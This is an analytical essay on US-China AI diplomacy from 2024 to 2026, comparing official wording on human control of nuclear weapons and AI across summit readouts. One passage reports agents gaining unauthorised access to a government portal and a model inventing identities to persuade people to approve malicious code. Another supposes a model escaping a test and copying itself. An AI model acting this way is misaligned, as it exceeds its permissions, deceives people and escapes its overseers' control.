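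Bessent, who led the American side on AI, said the aim was to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University's analysts thought this shifted the focus from military competition between the two countries to a threat they share. There is little need for a sentence on nuclear command in a dialogue about terrorists and criminals.

Xi himself adopted the language of human control in talks at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, he called on the two countries to guard together against the misuse of AI and said 要保持人类对人工智能技术的管控, roughly "we must maintain human management and control of AI technology". His reported remarks on AI do not mention nuclear or military use. According to the readout, Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

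The word 管控 combines "manage" with "control". Chinese officials often use it for problems they want to contain, such as disagreements with other countries, and it is a little looser than 控制, the word for "control" in the Lima clause. The call for human control also appears here in Xi's own remarks, whereas the Lima clause was among the points on which both presidents agreed.

Given the events of the months before the summit, Xi's phrase "human control" most naturally refers to the problem of advanced AI systems escaping their developers' control, whereas the negotiators in 2024 were concerned with human control of nuclear weapons. ChinaTechNews describes several incidents from those months in which AI had acted without human oversight. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities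 and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Many in the industry were calling for stricter regulation. Chinese leaders had at first dismissed such warnings as fearmongering that would help the United States, but by the time of the summit they seemed keen to cooperate.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

Each government published its own account of what the two sides had agreed at the September summit. The accounts match closely:

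| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term. When a reporter for China's state broadcaster asked the foreign ministry about it on 26 September, the ministry answered that China "respects" the American wording, according to CCTV News, but Chinese officials continued to say "AI".

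Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls these results a consensus the two sides reached during the visit, so the results have clear official backing in China. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) shows that Beijing was still promoting the dialogue two days later.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a commerce ministry spokesperson's announcement that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The November exchange was apparently meant to follow this session. The 2024 Geneva meeting, in which China's foreign ministry took part, belonged to an earlier series of talks.

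The change in who held the preparatory talks may have affected the wording. Wang Yi and Sullivan prepared for the Lima meeting. In September 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade, held the preparatory talks. Neither man is responsible for nuclear policy, so they had less reason to bring up nuclear command.

The agenda that Chinese media expected for November was civilian too. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiating team. It describes three likely subjects:

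- how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major" risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each country has to report, how quickly, and what follows if it fails to
- how to include more countries in the discussion

The incidents that Yuyuan Tantian mentions involve AI models running out of control or escaping, and none involves a weapon. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. A false warning from a military radar could be one of them, but neither government had said so. The two militaries might also be unwilling to report such an event through trade officials.

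It is also uncertain whether the November exchange took place. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the summit, the Chinese financial outlet Caixin published Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next. A caption in the article still described the exchange as due that month.

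No public report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. The officials may have met without announcing it, or delayed the session. The Americans could also count the talks in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent and He Lifeng were both there and Bessent had linked the talks to the exchange beforehand.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's readout has one sentence on human control, at the end of a long paragraph of Xi's remarks. Xi said the two countries should improve communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks, and 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

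The sentence comes after passages on Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. The readout does not mention military or nuclear uses of AI. The website of the People's Liberation Army carried the same Xinhua text and added nothing on the subject. According to the readout, Trump said he wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

The next day Bessent gave a much more specific account on the American television channel CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as calling the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. He described it in three ways:

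- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These descriptions differ in scope. A drone that finds and attacks a single truck without human approval would break the rule in the first description, which covers any military decision. It would probably comply with the other two, because destroying one truck is hardly a major operation. A nuclear attack falls under all three, so if Bessent's account is right, the leaders' agreement covers the main case in the Lima statement and also extends to conventional war.

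Bessent's version is weaker in another respect, because he speaks only of a human being *involved* in a decision, while the Lima statement requires human *control* of it. An officer who watches a screen while software chooses the moment to attack is involved but has little control. But Bessent, a finance minister, was speaking off the cuff in an interview and may not have considered the difference.

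The wording since Lima can be set side by side:

| Occasion | Whose words | Wording | What people should control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both presidents | 由人类控制核武器使用的决定 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN paper, 2025 | Chinese government | 由人控制相关武器系统 | Relevant weapon systems |
| White paper, November 2025 | Chinese government | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Relevant weapon systems |
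| White House talks, September 2026 | Xi | 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控 | AI technology |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Chinese readout) | Xi | 人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Bessent) | Bessent, describing both leaders' view | "humans should always be involved" | Military decisions that AI makes |

Xi's sentence in Shenzhen is firmer than the one in September because it uses 控制, the same word for "control" as the Lima clause, and adds "always". The firmer wording may just be a drafter's choice of style.

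His sentence is also much broader than the Lima statement. If a company's AI model escaped from a test and began copying itself onto other computers, it would no longer be under human control, although no weapon was involved. But the sentence misses a case that the Lima statement covers. A launch system with no AI, only earthquake sensors and a timer, could be built to fire missiles if the sensors detected nuclear explosions and nobody reset the timer. No person would control that decision, so the system would break the Lima statement, at least as it reads in English, but it would not break a rule about AI.

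#### Whether the accounts conflict

The two accounts are compatible. Both contain the word "always", which hints that they describe the same part of the conversation. Xi may have agreed that people should stay in charge of military AI, and the Chinese drafters may have recorded this as a general remark about all AI. Or Xi may have made only the general remark, and Trump's team may have given it a military meaning. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

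Bessent also says both presidents agreed to this point, but the Chinese readout's paragraph on what the two sides agreed covers an action plan for the relationship and contains nothing on AI.

An omission from the main Chinese readout is weak evidence by itself, because Beijing may publish the missing point a few hours later, as it did in Lima. After Bessent announced that he and He Lifeng had agreed on an emergency hotline for AI incidents, a *New York Times* journalist asked the foreign ministry on 24 September to confirm it, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026). Within two days, Beijing had published its own text on a "communication channel", again supporting the American account.

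By early December, China seems to have neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's claim about military decisions. Given those precedents, the silence makes it somewhat less likely that Beijing sees his version as an agreed text. It does not show that Bessent was wrong, because Chinese officials could easily ignore a television remark, whereas the hotline was a practical arrangement that the two governments had to announce together. The Americans had not added much detail either. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

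### Dilution, absorption or a settled matter

#### Diluting the pledge

Saalman's reading is the most worrying for Washington. She thinks China's return to the general wording, together with its rapid progress in AI and its nuclear modernisation, suggests that its posture is "subject to ambiguity and change". On this view, Beijing made Biden a specific promise and has since been replacing it with vaguer ones. Beijing would have a reason to do this. Perry World House points out that governments like to stay flexible while they work out how to use a new technology, and AI could be useful in China's new early-warning systems.

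The vague wording is older than the specific wording, which counts against this explanation. Beijing has called for human control of relevant weapon systems since 2021, and the nuclear formula is known only from its accounts of the Lima meeting. The white paper therefore repeats Beijing's usual language rather than cutting the formula from a text that had contained it. Dilution also does not explain well why Xi personally took up the theme of human control in 2026, when he could have dropped it.

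Like Beijing, the White House did not mention nuclear weapons in its September text on AI, at least as ChinaTechNews quotes it. Saalman sees uncertainty on the American side too, because Washington published no nuclear posture review in 2025.

#### Absorbing it into a broader principle

Beijing may instead see the nuclear pledge as one application of a general rule that people should control AI. The texts offer some support for this. In its 2025 UN paper, China promotes the idea of "people-centred" military AI, a phrase Xi also used at the White House, and offers to discuss it further with other countries. Jiang notes that the white paper was the first to devote a chapter to security in emerging fields such as space, cyberspace and AI, which suggests that officials were trying to build a wider doctrine.

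If the drafters meant the general rule to cover nuclear weapons, they left out the obvious step of saying that "relevant" systems include nuclear ones. They also cited the 2021 and 2023 documents as the basis of China's position, but not the only statement in which Xi had applied human control to nuclear weapons. And a rule about AI does not cover every case that the specific nuclear rule covers, such as the launch system with the timer.

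The 2026 statements fit this explanation less well than the 2025 ones. The 2026 statements came from a dialogue about AI models that escape or fall into the wrong hands, so Xi may have been addressing a new issue without intending to restate the earlier position in broader terms.

#### Treating it as settled

A third possibility is that Beijing sees no need to repeat a promise it has already made. The Lima wording gives this some support because it refers to *maintaining* human control, as though nothing needed to change. Chinese scholars still treat the statement as valid, and Fudan University described it as a milestone 18 months after the meeting. In Shenzhen, Xi said the key to good relations was to act on the consensus between leaders, but he had just reviewed his recent meetings with Trump, so he was probably not thinking of Lima.

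But Beijing does not usually stop mentioning promises that it considers settled. It has repeated its no-first-use pledge for more than 60 years. In the white paper, it recalls nuclear statements from 1994, 1998, 2000 and 2022, two of which, like the Lima statement, are simple declarations, in their case that missiles have no targets. If the Lima statement had the same standing, officials would have had good reason to add it to the list, since this would have made China look responsible and required no concession. Confirming Bessent's account would have required none either.

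#### A simpler explanation for part of the record

The change may be due as much to Washington as to Beijing, although all three interpretations treat it as Beijing's decision. Biden's officials spent more than a year negotiating for the nuclear sentence. Trump's officials wanted a hotline and protection against criminals who might obtain powerful AI, and there is no public sign that they asked Xi to repeat the 2024 wording. If nobody asked, its absence from the 2026 summit readouts is weak evidence of China's intentions.

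That cannot explain the white paper, which Beijing wrote by itself a year after Lima. The white paper's omission of the statement is the best evidence for dilution. But its drafters might have regarded the statement as a matter of AI governance, left it out of the nuclear part, and used their standard wording in the part on AI. Absorption fits the 2025 documents a little better than dilution, mainly because they continue a position Beijing held before Lima, but the evidence is too thin to rule either out.

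Asking Beijing directly to repeat the Lima sentence would be more informative than comparing texts again. Reuters reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the Americans proposed the sentence there and Xi readily repeated it, that would suggest Beijing considers the matter settled. If Chinese officials offered only the general sentence about AI, they would have to explain why they no longer accepted wording they had accepted in 2024.
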